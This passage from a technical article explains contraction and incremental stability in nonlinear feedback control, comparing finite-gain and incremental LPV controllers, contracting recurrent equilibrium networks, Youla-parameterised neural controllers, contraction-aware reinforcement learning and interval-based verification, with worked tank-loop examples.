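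After t steps, the gap between two errors is at most 0.8^t of its starting size. It falls below 5 per cent within 14 steps and to about 1 per cent within 20. With a constant inflow, the error therefore covers at least 95 per cent of the distance to its final value in 14 steps, whatever the size of the change. The linear loop with a factor of 0.8 always took exactly 14 steps to do this, while a contracting loop takes at most 14, and the number may vary with the size of the change.

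Under a constant inflow, the error has only one steady state, because the distance between two steady states would have to both stay the same and shrink by a fifth at each step. The error also converges to this steady state. Because the inflow is constant, e(t) and e(t+1) are the starting points of two trajectories with the same input, so each move of the error is at most 0.8 times the size of the previous one. After a move of size s, all the remaining moves add up to at most 4·s.

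An operator can use this sum to decide when to end a test. The linear loop with a slow mode was changing by less than 0.001 per step when it was still 0.09 from its final value. With a proven contraction rate of 0.8, a loop that changes by 0.001 in a step is at most 0.004 from its final value.

Similarly, if the inflow repeats every 24 steps, a trajectory and a copy of it delayed by 24 steps receive the same input. Contraction makes them converge, so the error ends up repeating every 24 steps too. It cannot settle into a cycle with a period that the inflow lacks, whereas under the two-slope policy it settled into a cycle even though the inflow was constant.

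Finally, suppose that two inflows differ by at most D at every step. If w(t) is the distance between the two errors, then

w(t+1) ≤ 0.8·w(t) + D

Starting from equal errors, w can reach D, then 1.8·D, then 2.44·D, and it never exceeds

D·(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = D/(1 − 0.8) = 5·D

An engineer who has recorded the response to one inflow can therefore predict the response to any other inflow that stays within 0.1 of it, with an error of at most 0.5. The factor of 5 is the smallest that holds for every policy in the permitted range, because under π(e) = −0.2·e, a constant inflow difference of D produces a gap between the responses that approaches 5·D.

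In a loop with several states, the matrix J of partial derivatives takes the place of the slope. Pavlov and van de Wouw (2017), in *Convergent Systems*, give a sufficient condition for continuous time that goes back to the mathematician B. P. Demidovich. There must be fixed positive definite matrices P and Q with

P·J + Jᵀ·P ≤ −Q at every state and input

The matrix P determines how much each state counts in the distance between two trajectories. This weighted distance shrinks from the start, but the ordinary distance may first grow by up to a factor of K. The limits above then include this factor, so 5·D becomes 5·K·D. If K is 10, the limit is 50·D, which may be too loose to be useful.

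Pavlov and van de Wouw also show that the closed loop of a stable linear plant and a memoryless policy is incrementally stable if the two meet the small-gain condition. For such plants, bounding the policy's Lipschitz constant is therefore one way to prove the incremental stability that advocates of contraction want.

### How far a wrong plant model can shift the trajectory

Contraction limits the effect of errors in the plant model. This matters because advocates of policy bounds object that a closed-loop proof is only as reliable as that model. Suppose that the real tank's next error differs from the model's prediction by at most δ when both start from the same error with the same action and inflow. If an engineer simulates the model alongside the real tank, the two trajectories differ by at most δ after one step. In the next step, contraction shrinks that gap to at most 0.8·δ, and the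 model mismatch adds at most δ again. This gives the same sum as before, so the real trajectory stays within 5·δ of the simulated one, however long the run.

With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05. If the designer knows only that the policy has a Lipschitz bound of 0.5, the gap may grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and the limit after 20 steps is about 66.

Only the model needs to be contracting for this result. The real loop might have two steady states or a small permanent oscillation, but any two of its trajectories under the same inflow end up within 10·δ of each other.

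It is hard to find a δ that holds at every error the tank can reach, including untested ones. A small unmodelled leak with a limited flow is easy to bound, but an incorrect valve gain is harder because the resulting model error grows with the action. Suppose the policy's slope is −1.8 and the valve delivers 11 per cent more flow than the model assumes. The effective slope is then about −2, and the loop barely contracts. A policy with slopes between −1 and −0.2 guarantees the same rate of 0.8, but it keeps the loop contracting until the valve delivers twice the modelled flow. A designer concerned about valve error should therefore check the range of slopes as well as the rate.

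Even with the 5·δ limit, engineers still have to extrapolate to judge how wrong the plant model could be where they have no data. But they only have to judge the error over a single time step, and they often know the physics of a single step well.

### A finite-gain controller that fails its step specifications

Finite gain is easier to design for than incremental gain, so a designer might hope that it is enough. Scorletti, Fromion and de Hillerin (2015), in *Toward nonlinear tracking and rejection using LPV control*, present a plant for which it is not:

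ẋ₁ = −100·φ(x₁) − 70·x₂ + 300·u

ẋ₂ = 70·x₁ − 14·x₂

y = x₁

Here u is the control action, y is the measured output, and a dot marks a rate of change. The function φ is the only nonlinear part. *Nonlinear Tracking and Rejection using Linear Parameter-Varying Control* gives its formula:

- φ(x) = 0.9·x³ − 2·|x|·x + 1.2·x when x lies between −5/3 and 5/3
- φ(x) = 2·x − 2.72 when x is above 5/3
- φ(x) = 2·x + 2.72 when x is below −5/3

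The specifications are ordinary. The output must follow a setpoint step within 0.1 seconds with no lasting error, and the controller must reject a step disturbance at the plant's input and not use too much control energy.

Scorletti and colleagues first designed a standard LPV controller. They wrote φ(x₁) as θ·x₁, treated θ as a measured coefficient that could vary in any way between 0 and 2, and let the controller's coefficients depend on θ. They added an integral term and weighting functions that express the specifications. An optimisation program then found a controller that kept the finite gain of the weighted loop below 1 for every such variation of θ. The real plant corresponds to one of these variations, so the guarantee applies to it.

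With no setpoint and no disturbance, the output returned to zero from several starting states, as guaranteed. With a square-wave setpoint and, after 4 seconds, a step disturbance, the loop met neither the tracking nor the rejection specification. According to the paper, it might meet them for inputs close to zero, where the design reduces to a linear one.

A second controller for the same task also had an integral term, but it was designed to keep the incremental gain of the weighted loop below 1. This controller was linear, with one extra input that received the measured nonlinear term. It met both specifications in the same test.

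The two designs use different information about φ. The first uses the ratio φ(x)/x, which is never negative. The second uses the slope of φ, because the slope determines whether two nearby trajectories approach each other, and this slope falls to about −0.28 near x = 0.74. If u is constant, small deviations from a steady state there follow

δẋ₁ = 28·δx₁ − 70·δx₂

δẋ₂ = 70·δx₁ − 14·δx₂

The coefficients 28 and −14, which describe how each deviation affects its own rate of change, have a positive sum, which in a linear system means that some deviation grows. The uncontrolled plant is unstable around every steady output between about 0.51 and 0.97, which includes the level of 0.75 marked on the plots of the test. In the first design the corresponding sum is −100·θ − 14, which is negative for every θ from 0 to 2. The model behind the first controller therefore did not include the instability,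 and nothing in the design required the controller to correct it.

Scorletti and colleagues also show that finite gain does not ensure a unique response to a periodic input. They put a lightly damped linear system in feedback with a saturating element and applied the input sin(2t). After nearly 2,000 seconds, the loop could still be in either of two steady oscillations, so a single test would have shown only one of them.

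### Why the integral term did not help

An integral term stops changing only when the error is zero. A stable linear loop settles under a constant input, so adding an integral term gives perfect tracking. A nonlinear loop with finite gain may not settle. It can oscillate forever without violating the gain bound, because a constant disturbance keeps adding to the input's total size over time, and the bound on the output's total size grows with it.

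Koelewijn and colleagues examined the failure in a smaller example, the plant ẋ = −x − x³ + u with a disturbance d added to u. Their controller accumulates the error r − x in a variable z and applies

u = (5 + 2·x²)·z + (r − x)

They treated x² as a coefficient between 0 and 9 and calculated a finite gain of 0.98 for the weighted loop, which meets the specification of 1. They then simulated a setpoint of 0.5 with constant disturbances from 0 to −8. For disturbances near zero, the output reached the setpoint. For disturbances of −7 and −8, it oscillated around the setpoint indefinitely, although x² stayed between 0 and 9.

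The loop's equations show where the change occurs. At the steady state x = 0.5, the accumulated error must be z = (0.625 − d)/5.5 to cancel the disturbance. If x then rises slightly, three things happen:

- the plant and the term r − x push it back with a strength of 2 + 3·x², which is 2.75
- the factor 5 + 2·x² also rises, and the action pushes x further up with a strength of 4·x·z, which is 2·z
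- the accumulator starts to fall, but it reacts only with a delay

The steady state is unstable when 2·z exceeds 2.75, which happens when d is below about −6.94. This agrees with the simulations. The upward push is zero at the origin because x is zero, so a stability proof there cannot account for it. An LPV analysis cannot account for it at any other steady state either, because it treats x² as a coefficient that varies independently of x.

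The general argument in the 2020 paper is similar. A standard LPV proof constructs an energy-like function that decreases towards the origin. When Koelewijn and colleagues centre the same function on a different steady state, an extra term appears:

Z = A(ρ)·ξ̄ + B(ρ)·w̄

Here ξ̄ is the steady state, w̄ is the constant input, ρ is the varying coefficient, and A and B are the loop's matrices. In a linear loop, A and B are constant, so Z is zero by the definition of a steady state. Z is also zero at the origin, where ξ̄ and w̄ are both zero. At any other steady state, Z can be nonzero whenever ρ differs from its steady value. It then acts like a disturbance generated inside the loop, and the function can increase.

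In their example, they could confirm convergence for only about 40 per cent of the intended range of setpoints and disturbances (setpoints up to 0.8 and disturbances up to 3.2 in either direction). They chose the controller's parameters to demonstrate the problem, and they note that another energy-like function might prove stability where this one does not.

A contracting loop cannot fail in this way. Under a constant setpoint and disturbance, it settles to a steady state, where the integral term can be constant only if the error is zero. *Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection for Nonlinear Systems Using LPV Control* (Koelewijn, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design method on this basis and reports significant improvements over standard LPV controllers in simulations and experiments.

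The earlier version, *Nonlinear Tracking and Rejection using Linear Parameter-Varying Control*, compares a standard and an incremental controller on a simulated mass on a stiffening spring. When the setpoint jumped from 0 to 0.5 metres with no disturbance, the two controllers performed about equally well. When a constant force of −16 newtons also acted on the mass, the standard controller oscillated and the incremental one still tracked smoothly. A test with only the setpoint step would therefore not have revealed the standard controller's problem.

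The laboratory experiment gave the same result on a motor that turns an unbalanced disk. The disturbance was equivalent to 50 volts, although the team limited the motor's supply to 10, and the team concedes that one this large will probably never occur on the real machine. The incremental controllers also had an estimator for the unknown disturbance and a feedforward term that supplies the action needed at the target, both of which the standard controllers lacked. If the estimator cannot identify the disturbance, the method no longer guarantees convergence to the setpoint, although the loop remains stable. These experiments therefore do not isolate the effect of incremental stability. The earlier pair of controllers from Scorletti's team is a cleaner comparison, because both relied on feedback and an integral term.

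### Which linear properties return

Pavlov and van de Wouw call a system "convergent" if each input leads to one bounded steady-state response that attracts every trajectory. The term comes from Soviet work of the 1950s. Convergence and incremental stability differ in general, but they are equivalent inside a closed, bounded region that trajectories cannot leave. Pavlov and van de Wouw consider convergent systems similar to linear ones in many ways, although superposition does not hold.

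The table combines their account with a comparison by Scorletti and colleagues. "No" means the property is not guaranteed, although a particular loop may have it.

| Property | Stable linear loop | Finite gain | Contraction and incremental gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust stability | yes | yes | yes |
| The effect of the starting state disappears | yes | no | yes |
| A constant input gives a constant output | yes | no | yes |
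| A periodic input gives an output with the same period | yes | no | yes |
| Similar inputs give similar outputs | yes | no | yes |
| Doubling the input doubles the output | yes | no | no |
| Responses to separate inputs add up | yes | no | no |
| The frequency response is the same at every amplitude | yes | no | no |

The last three properties all depend on superposition. A tank policy that satisfies the slope condition shows how far a contracting loop can depart from them:

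- π(e) = −0.5·e when e lies between −1 and 1
- π(e) = −0.2·e − 0.3 when e is above 1
- π(e) = −0.2·e + 0.3 when e is below −1

A constant inflow of 0.4 produces a steady error of 0.8. Under superposition, an inflow of 2 would produce an error of 4, but the actual error is 8.5. The time the error takes to come within 5 per cent of its final value also varies, from 5 steps after a setpoint change of 1 to 7 steps after a change of 5. Both are within the guaranteed 14 steps.

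The same policy has a different frequency response at each amplitude. The table gives the size of the steady error divided by the size A of the inflow, for the slowest possible inflow, which is constant, and the fastest, which changes sign at every step:

| A | Constant inflow | Inflow alternating between A and −A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.58 |

If the loop were linear, all the numbers in a column would be the same. Here the response to the slow inflow more than doubles as the inflow grows, while the response to the fast one weakens slightly. The guaranteed factor of 5 holds throughout, but an engineer who had measured only the first row would badly underestimate the error under a large, steady inflow.

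Engineers can still use frequency responses for contracting loops if they record the input's amplitude as well as its frequency. Pavlov and van de Wouw show that the steady-state response to the input a·sin(ωt) is a continuous function of a·sin(ωt), a·cos(ωt) and ω. Engineers can therefore plot the output's size against frequency, with a separate curve for each input amplitude.

For feedback loops with a linear part and one nonlinear function, a fast iterative method can compute the steady response to any periodic input. It alternates between the two parts because the linear part is easy to calculate frequency by frequency and the nonlinear function moment by moment. Under the small-gain condition, each round brings the estimate closer to the true response, whatever the first guess. Engineers have used the method to tune a controller for a wafer stage, the moving table in a chip-making machine.

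Inputs that contain several frequencies are harder to analyse because superposition fails. *Frequency Response of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) handles them by enlarging the model that generates the inputs and analysing each combination as a separate input. Testing a contracting tank loop with daily and hourly inflow cycles separately therefore does not determine how it will respond to both together.

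## How a learned controller is made contracting

In the tank loop, a designer can check for contraction from the policy's slope. That is rarely possible when a neural policy controls a plant with several states, some of them unmeasured. Researchers make such loops contracting in two ways. Some build the controller from parts that keep the loop contracting whatever the network's weights are. Others train an ordinary network with a penalty wherever the loop fails to contract, then try to prove that no failures remain.

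### A network that contracts for any weights

The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay and colleagues is a network with memory. It receives an input u(t), updates an internal state x(t) and produces an output y(t):

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B₁·w(t) + B₂·u(t) + b_x

y(t) = C₂·x(t) + D₂₁·w(t) + D₂₂·u(t) + b_y

w(t) = σ(C₁·x(t) + D₁₁·w(t) + D₁₂·u(t) + b_v)

The vector w holds the outputs of the neurons, and σ is their activation function, whose slope must lie between 0 and 1. The other letters stand for weight matrices and constants that training adjusts. Without w, the equations would describe a linear system.

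Because w appears on both sides of the last equation, the neurons can depend on one another, and a program must solve the equation for w at each time step. The solution is the "equilibrium" in the name. If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, as in an ordinary layered network, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the program can compute them in order.

To prove contraction, take two copies of the network with the same input and different starting states. Write Δx for the difference between their states, Δv for the difference between the inputs to their neurons and Δw for the difference between the neurons' outputs. The input u and the constants cancel. Since the slope of σ is between 0 and 1, each Δw_i has the same sign as Δv_i and is no larger, so Δw_i·(Δv_i − Δw_i) is never negative. The proof needs no other fact about the neurons. It requires a positive definite matrix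 P and positive numbers c_i such that, for every possible non-zero difference,

Δx(t+1)ᵀ·P·Δx(t+1) < Δx(t)ᵀ·P·Δx(t) − 2·Σ c_i·Δw_i·(Δv_i − Δw_i)

The sum can only add to the decrease, so the distance weighted by P shrinks at every step. The inequality holds exactly when a certain matrix built from the weights is positive definite. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* points out that this condition also guarantees exactly one solution for w.

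An ordinary training update would soon violate the condition. Earlier methods restored it by solving a constrained optimisation problem during training, which is slow for large networks. Revay and colleagues instead start with a positive definite matrix and derive the weights from it. They take any matrix X and form

H = XᵀX + ε·I

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. H is always positive definite. They then cut H into blocks and calculate the weights from those blocks. This is called a free, or direct, parameterisation, because training can change X in any way at all.

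The smallest case has one state and no neurons, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t). The formula for the weight is then

a = 2·h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂)

where h₁₁, h₁₂ and h₂₂ are the entries of H. A positive definite H has h₁₂² < h₁₁·h₂₂. The square root of h₁₁·h₂₂ is at most (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2, so a always lies between −1 and 1. For example, if X has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then a is about 0.67. Multiplying X by 100 leaves a almost unchanged. No choice of X can produce an unstable system.

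The full formula also handles the neurons, and variants let a designer set the contraction rate or a Lipschitz bound on the map from inputs to outputs. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) proves that a REN with enough states and neurons can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system as closely as desired, provided the inputs are bounded.

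A contracting network does not by itself make the closed loop contracting. A policy without memory is trivially contracting because it has no internal state, yet the memoryless two-slope policy made the tank diverge. The designer also has to control what the network receives from the plant.

### Feeding the network only prediction errors

Youla and Kučera found a suitable arrangement for linear controllers in the 1970s. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extend it to neural controllers. They call the result a Youla-REN, and it works as follows at each time step:

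1. A base controller, which already makes the loop contracting, computes an action û(t).
2. An observer, which simulates the plant alongside the real one, predicts the measurement ŷ(t).
3. The controller subtracts the prediction from the real measurement to get the prediction error s(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t).
4. A contracting system Q, the Youla parameter, turns the prediction errors into an extra action ũ(t). In a Youla-REN, Q is a REN.
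5. The plant receives u(t) = û(t) + ũ(t). The observer receives the same u(t), so that its next prediction accounts for the extra action.

In the tank loop, let the base controller be −0.5·e. The predicted error is e(t−1) + u(t−1), and the measured error also contains the inflow d(t−1). The prediction error s(t) is therefore exactly d(t−1), and the loop becomes

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + ũ(t) + d(t)

With a constant inflow of 0.4, the base controller alone leaves a steady error of 0.8. If Q is −s(t), the error goes 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and continues towards zero, because the extra action cancels the inflow that the observer has just detected.

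A badly trained Q, such as −5·s(t), would overcompensate and leave a steady error of −3.2, which is worse than having no Q. The loop would still contract at a rate of 0.5, because two trajectories under the same inflow have the same prediction errors and so receive the same extra action, which cancels in their difference. If the learned part instead acted directly on the level error, as −5·e, each error would be −4.5 times the one before.

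Q has to be contracting because it may have memory, and if its state could grow without limit, so could its action. When Q is contracting, two copies of it that start in different states produce extra actions that converge, and the difference in the tank's level then dies away.

### Why contraction survives

The tank example works because Q's actions have no effect on the prediction errors it receives. Signals therefore pass in one direction, from the disturbance to the prediction error, then to the extra action, then to the plant. A chain of contracting and Lipschitz systems is itself contracting and Lipschitz.

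The same is true of every linear plant, even if the sensors measure only some of its states. Suppose the plant follows

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + d_x(t), with measurement y(t) = C·x(t) + d_y(t)

The observer applies the same equation to its estimate x̂, leaves out the unknown disturbance and adds a correction G·s(t), where G is a fixed matrix. Subtracting the two equations gives the estimation error x̃ = x − x̂:

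x̃(t+1) = (A − G·C)·x̃(t) + d_x(t) − G·d_y(t)

The term B·u(t) has disappeared, so no action can affect the estimation error or the prediction error that follows from it. Wang and colleagues write the whole closed loop as

z = T₀(d) + T₁(Q(T₂(d)))

where z collects the plant's states and actions, d collects the disturbances, and T₀, T₁ and T₂ are stable linear systems. T₀ gives the response without Q, T₂ turns disturbances into prediction errors, and T₁ gives the plant's response to the extra action. If the incremental gains of these systems are γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ and Q has gain γ_Q, the closed loop's incremental gain is at most γ₀ + γ₁·γ_Q·γ₂.

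Wang and colleagues also prove the converse. For a linear plant, any controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz is equivalent to the base controller plus some contracting and Lipschitz Q. The structure therefore excludes no controller that meets these requirements.

Barbara and colleagues prove both results for nonlinear plants whose states are all measured exactly. For these plants, the observer uses the plant's own equation to predict x(t) from x(t−1) and u(t−1), so the prediction error equals the last disturbance, as in the tank. If a nonlinear plant is only partly measured, the extra actions can influence the prediction errors, and an unknown disturbance can then destroy contraction.

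### What happens when the model is wrong

The proofs assume that the observer contains the right plant equation. Suppose the tank's valve delivers 10 per cent more flow than the observer expects. The prediction error becomes

s(t) = d(t−1) + 0.1·u(t−1)

It now includes the controller's own action, so signals can travel around a loop again. With Q(s) = −s, the tank stays stable until the valve delivers 60 per cent more flow than modelled, but with Q(s) = −5·s it becomes unstable at about 14 per cent more. The base controller alone would tolerate four times the modelled flow.

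A Lipschitz bound on Q deals with this problem through the incremental small-gain condition. When the valve error is 10 per cent, a change in the extra action changes the prediction errors by at most 0.14 times as much, so the loop remains contracting for any contracting Q with a Lipschitz bound below about 7.2. If the learned part received the level error directly, its bound would have to be below 0.5. The Youla limit is this much higher only when the model is fairly good, because the limit falls as the valve error rises.

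### Two experiments beyond the training conditions

Barbara and colleagues tested whether the guarantee matters in practice on a linear-quadratic-Gaussian task, which has a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. The optimal controller for such tasks is known, so they could compare each learned policy with it. They chose a classic two-state unstable plant whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin when the noise and the cost weight are large, so good policies are close to unstable ones.

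Both kinds of policy in the experiment added a REN to the same base controller. The REN received prediction errors in the Youla policies and the measurements directly in the "residual" policies. The team trained ten policies of each kind on simulated runs of 100 seconds.

The Youla policies converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. The residual policies never came close to that cost, and they sometimes became visibly unstable during training. More worryingly, after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, residual policies had a lower cost than the base controller over the 100 seconds and appeared to stabilise the plant, but they became unstable in longer simulations.

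A 100-second run can end before a slowly growing deviation becomes obvious. A deviation that starts at 0.001 and grows by 5 per cent per second is only 0.13 after 100 seconds but reaches 17 after 200. A contraction proof avoids this problem because it covers runs of any length.

The cart-pole task added uncertainty about the plant. A cart had to balance a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The observer used a mass of 0.2 kg, and the base controller was tuned to be stable over the whole range. Each training batch for the learned policies used 64 randomly chosen masses.

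Because a wrong mass makes the prediction errors depend on the actions, the team used the small-gain condition to set a Lipschitz bound on Q. They also filtered the prediction errors so that Q could react more strongly at frequencies where its actions have little effect on later errors. With this filter, the bound was 1.7.

The Youla policies remained stable well beyond the training horizon, and their cost was close to the optimum for every pole mass. The residual policies worked well over most of the range but became unstable with light poles. Even with the lightest pole, the two kinds of policy behaved almost identically within the training horizon, and the residual policy diverged only after it.

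The linear-quadratic-Gaussian task is the cleaner comparison because its policies differed only in the signal the REN received. In the cart-pole task, the residual policies used a long short-term memory network, a standard recurrent network that the team found easier to train there than an unconstrained REN. The cart-pole plant was also a linearised simulation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Barbara and colleagues concede that longer training runs or better tuning might produce stable policies without the Youla structure. But an engineer would still need a way to tell whether a policy was stable, and could not do so from the cost over the training horizon.

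### Learning a contraction metric with the policy

A designer who has no base controller can train the policy first and look for a proof of contraction afterwards, or train the two together. The proof again needs a weighted distance. For example, consider the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4·x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂

If two trajectories start 1 apart in x₂, the ordinary distance between them rises to about 1.5 before it falls. If differences in x₂ count four times as much as differences in x₁, the weighted distance starts at 4 and falls continuously. The square of this weighted distance is δxᵀ·M·δx, where δx is the difference between the two states and M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 16.

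In a nonlinear loop, the right weighting may depend on the state, and a second neural network can supply it as M(x). This is the contraction metric. The loop is contracting if

Ṁ + M·J + Jᵀ·M + 2λ·M ≤ 0 at every state

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. J is again the closed loop's matrix of partial derivatives. Ṁ is the rate at which the metric changes as the state moves. With a constant M, this is Demidovich's condition again. The number λ is the decay rate in continuous time, and over a time step of length h it corresponds to a contraction rate of e^(−λh).

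If the eigenvalues of M(x) always lie between m_min and m_max, the ordinary distance between two trajectories is at most

√(m_max/m_min)·e^(−λt)

times its starting value. In their experiments, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, used a target λ of 0.5 and eigenvalue limits of 0.1 and 10. Even if the inequality held everywhere, the distance could therefore grow tenfold at first, and the bound would take 4.6 seconds to return to the starting distance.

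Their method, contraction-aware reinforcement learning (CARL), first fits a neural model of the plant to recorded data. It then alternates between training the metric and training the policy. To train the metric network, a program samples states at random, calculates the left side of the inequality and penalises positive values. The policy then receives the reward

R = 1/(1 + δxᵀ·M·δx)

where δx is now the distance from a reference path. The reward is 1 on the path and falls towards 0 far from it. Cho and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to find a policy with a high total reward.

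CARL was tested on four simulated vehicles with 4 to 10 states. On a six-state model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft, CARL's tracking error was 41 per cent lower than that of the next-best method, PPO with the ordinary distance in the reward. On the other three vehicles, the confidence intervals of CARL and its closest rival overlapped. CARL also followed a test path more accurately than its rivals on a small wheeled robot.

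These tracking results are encouraging but do not prove contraction. Cho and colleagues prove that if a contracting policy exists, the policy with the highest possible reward makes the tracking error go to zero. Training may not find that optimal policy, and nobody has shown that it did here.

Their theorem about exponential convergence is even harder to apply. It holds only if the discount factor, which sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one, is below e^(2λ̃h) − 1, where λ̃ is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5 and the wheeled robot's 10 actions per second, that limit is below 0.11, whereas the experiments used 0.99. With a factor of 0.11, rewards beyond the next action would hardly count in training, so the theorem covers few policies that anyone would want to use.

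### Contraction penalties for a walking robot

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, apply the idea to a four-legged robot. They keep the ordinary reward for the task and add a penalty when the loop contracts too slowly. With V = eᵀ·M(x)·e, where e is the difference from the desired motion, the penalty is

max(0, (V̇ + α·V)/V + ε)

Here α is the required decay rate of V, and ε is a safety margin. The penalty is zero when V falls fast enough.

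The metric network receives information available only in simulation, such as the exact position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass. The policy uses only sensor readings, so it can run on the real robot without the metric. In a handstand experiment, ContractionPPO kept the robot inside a small circle, while under PPO and two other methods trained with the same reward, the robot drifted off its platform.

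Zinage and colleagues describe the result as a certificate for the simulated closed loop. They limit the Lipschitz constants of both networks and derive bounds on the contraction rate from them. These limits restrict how quickly the contraction inequality can change between states. But a certificate also requires the inequality to hold with enough margin at enough states, and a penalty during training only encourages this. The analysis also assumes that the robot's equations are smooth, which is hard to reconcile with feet striking the ground.

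### Why a low loss is not a proof

A contraction loss, like a gradient penalty, is computed only at the states sampled in training, but the inequality has to hold at every state in the region. In the tank loop, a thousand samples between −5 and 5 leave gaps of about 0.01, and little can go wrong inside them if the policy's slope is limited. In ten dimensions, 100,000 samples amount to a grid with only about three values per dimension.

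Random sampling can miss a large region where the contraction inequality fails. Suppose it fails inside a box that covers a quarter of the range of each of ten state variables. The box contains about one millionth of the total volume, so 100,000 random samples have a 91 per cent chance of missing it, and the measured loss could then be exactly zero. A low but nonzero average loss is even weaker evidence of contraction, because it means at least one sampled state violates the inequality.

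This is worse because trajectories don't visit states at random. A feedback loop may drive the plant into the box where the condition fails and keep it there.

### Checking a whole region

To prove that the inequality holds across the region, a designer can divide the region into cells and show that it holds throughout each one. Interval analysis does this by replacing every number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it.

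The contracting tank policy with slopes of −0.5 and −0.2 is a convenient example. As a neural network, it is

π(e) = −0.5·e + 0.3·max(e − 1, 0) − 0.3·max(−e − 1, 0)

Each of the two units adds 0.3 to the slope when it is on and nothing when it is off. If the designer treats all errors from −5 to 5 as one cell, each unit could be on or off. Interval analysis then gives a policy slope between −0.5 and 0.1, so the slope of e + π(e) could be as large as 1.1. The true maximum is 0.8, but the check fails because the calculation allows both units to be on at once, which never happens.

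Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. For errors from 0 to 5, the last unit is certainly off, so the policy's slope is between −0.5 and −0.2 and the loop's slope is between 0.5 and 0.8. The other half gives the same result, so two cells are enough to prove contraction at a rate of 0.8 for every error in the region, including those never tested.

With several states, the designer has to check a matrix whose entries are ranges. One simple method is to take the largest value of each diagonal entry and the largest absolute value of every other entry. If the resulting matrix has no positive eigenvalue, then no symmetric matrix within the ranges has one. For example, with two states, if the diagonal entries lie between −3 and −2 and the others between −1 and 1, the matrix to check has −2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is −1, so the cell passes.

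When a cell fails the check, either the ranges were too wide or the loop is not contracting there, and the designer can only find out which by splitting the cell further and trying again. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten divisions per state give 10,000 cells for the four-state car in Cho's experiments and 10 billion for the ten-state quadrotor. Splitting only the difficult cells reduces the total, but a complete check of a walking robot by this method would still take an enormous amount of computation.

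The proof also doesn't cover trajectories that leave the region. In the tank example, the policy reduces an error of 5 to 3.7 before the inflow is added. An inflow of at most 1.3 in either direction therefore keeps the error between −5 and 5, and the proof applies indefinitely. A larger inflow can push the error out of that range.

### What the designer must already know

A Youla-REN needs the most preparation. The designer must already have a base controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, and a contracting observer that reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. If the plant is stable and contracting without control, the base controller can be zero. Otherwise the designer has to build one by conventional methods.

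Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, show how much work designing a base controller can take. For a ball suspended by a magnet, they could measure the ball's position and the coil's current but not the ball's speed, so they combined an observer that estimated the speed with a nonlinear controller designed from the plant's equations. For a pendulum on a rotating arm, they needed one controller to swing it upward, another to balance it within 30 degrees of vertical, and an observer for the speeds. Networks without a base controller took much longer to train and finished with a higher cost than the base controllers alone.

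A learned metric requires a model or simulator, but no base controller or observer if the policy can measure the full state. The inequality depends on the model's derivatives as well as its predictions. A model error of 0.01·sin(100·x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can be as large as 1. A loop that contracts in such a model may therefore fail to contract on the real system.

Cho and colleagues tested how much the training data for the model matter. They compared CARL with C3M, an earlier method that trains the policy directly on violations of the contraction inequality. One model used 100,000 samples spread evenly over the states. Another used 10,000 samples from typical paths, which is closer to what an engineer could collect from a real machine. The table gives the tracking errors, where lower is better:

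| Vehicle | C3M, even data | C3M, typical paths | CARL, even data | CARL, typical paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 states | 1.06 | 10.8 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft, 6 states | 29.6 | 33.2 | 7.49 | 7.87 |
| Landing drone, 6 states | 2.63 | 3.88 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Quadrotor, 10 states | 6.97 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 5.75 |

On the car, C3M's error rose tenfold, while CARL's rose by about a third. Cho and colleagues suggest that CARL is less sensitive because the model affects its policy only through the reward, which is highest on the reference path even if the metric is wrong. This makes CARL the more practical choice when the model is poor. It also means that good tracking by CARL is no evidence that the learned metric is valid for the real plant.

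## The case for weaker or regional guarantees

Some plants do not contract everywhere under any controller, usually because a valve or heater has a limit. Researchers have therefore studied weaker properties that such plants can satisfy. These may be enough for an engineer, who needs to compare the tested trajectories only with those the plant will actually follow.

### Plants that no controller can make contracting

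Suppose the valve in the tank loop can add or remove at most 1 unit per time step, and the policy sets the flow to −0.5·e up to that limit. Errors of 12 and 10 both produce a flow of −1, so they become 11 and 9, then 10 and 8. Their difference stays at 2 and starts to shrink only after the smaller error falls below 2.

Changing the policy does not avoid the problem. The flows at two errors can differ by at most 2 units, so the gap between the errors can close by at most 2 per step. Contraction with K = 10 and α = 0.8 would require a gap of 200 to shrink to 172 within 11 steps, but the valve can only reduce it to 178. For any other K and α, a large enough starting gap leads to the same contradiction.

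An integral term has a similar problem when the valve is at its limit. Two copies of a controller that differ only in their accumulated error might command flows of 5 and 8. If each valve can deliver at most 1, both tanks respond identically and both accumulators change by the same amount. The commands therefore stay 3 apart while both valves are saturated, which is forever if the valves are too small to bring the tanks to the setpoint.

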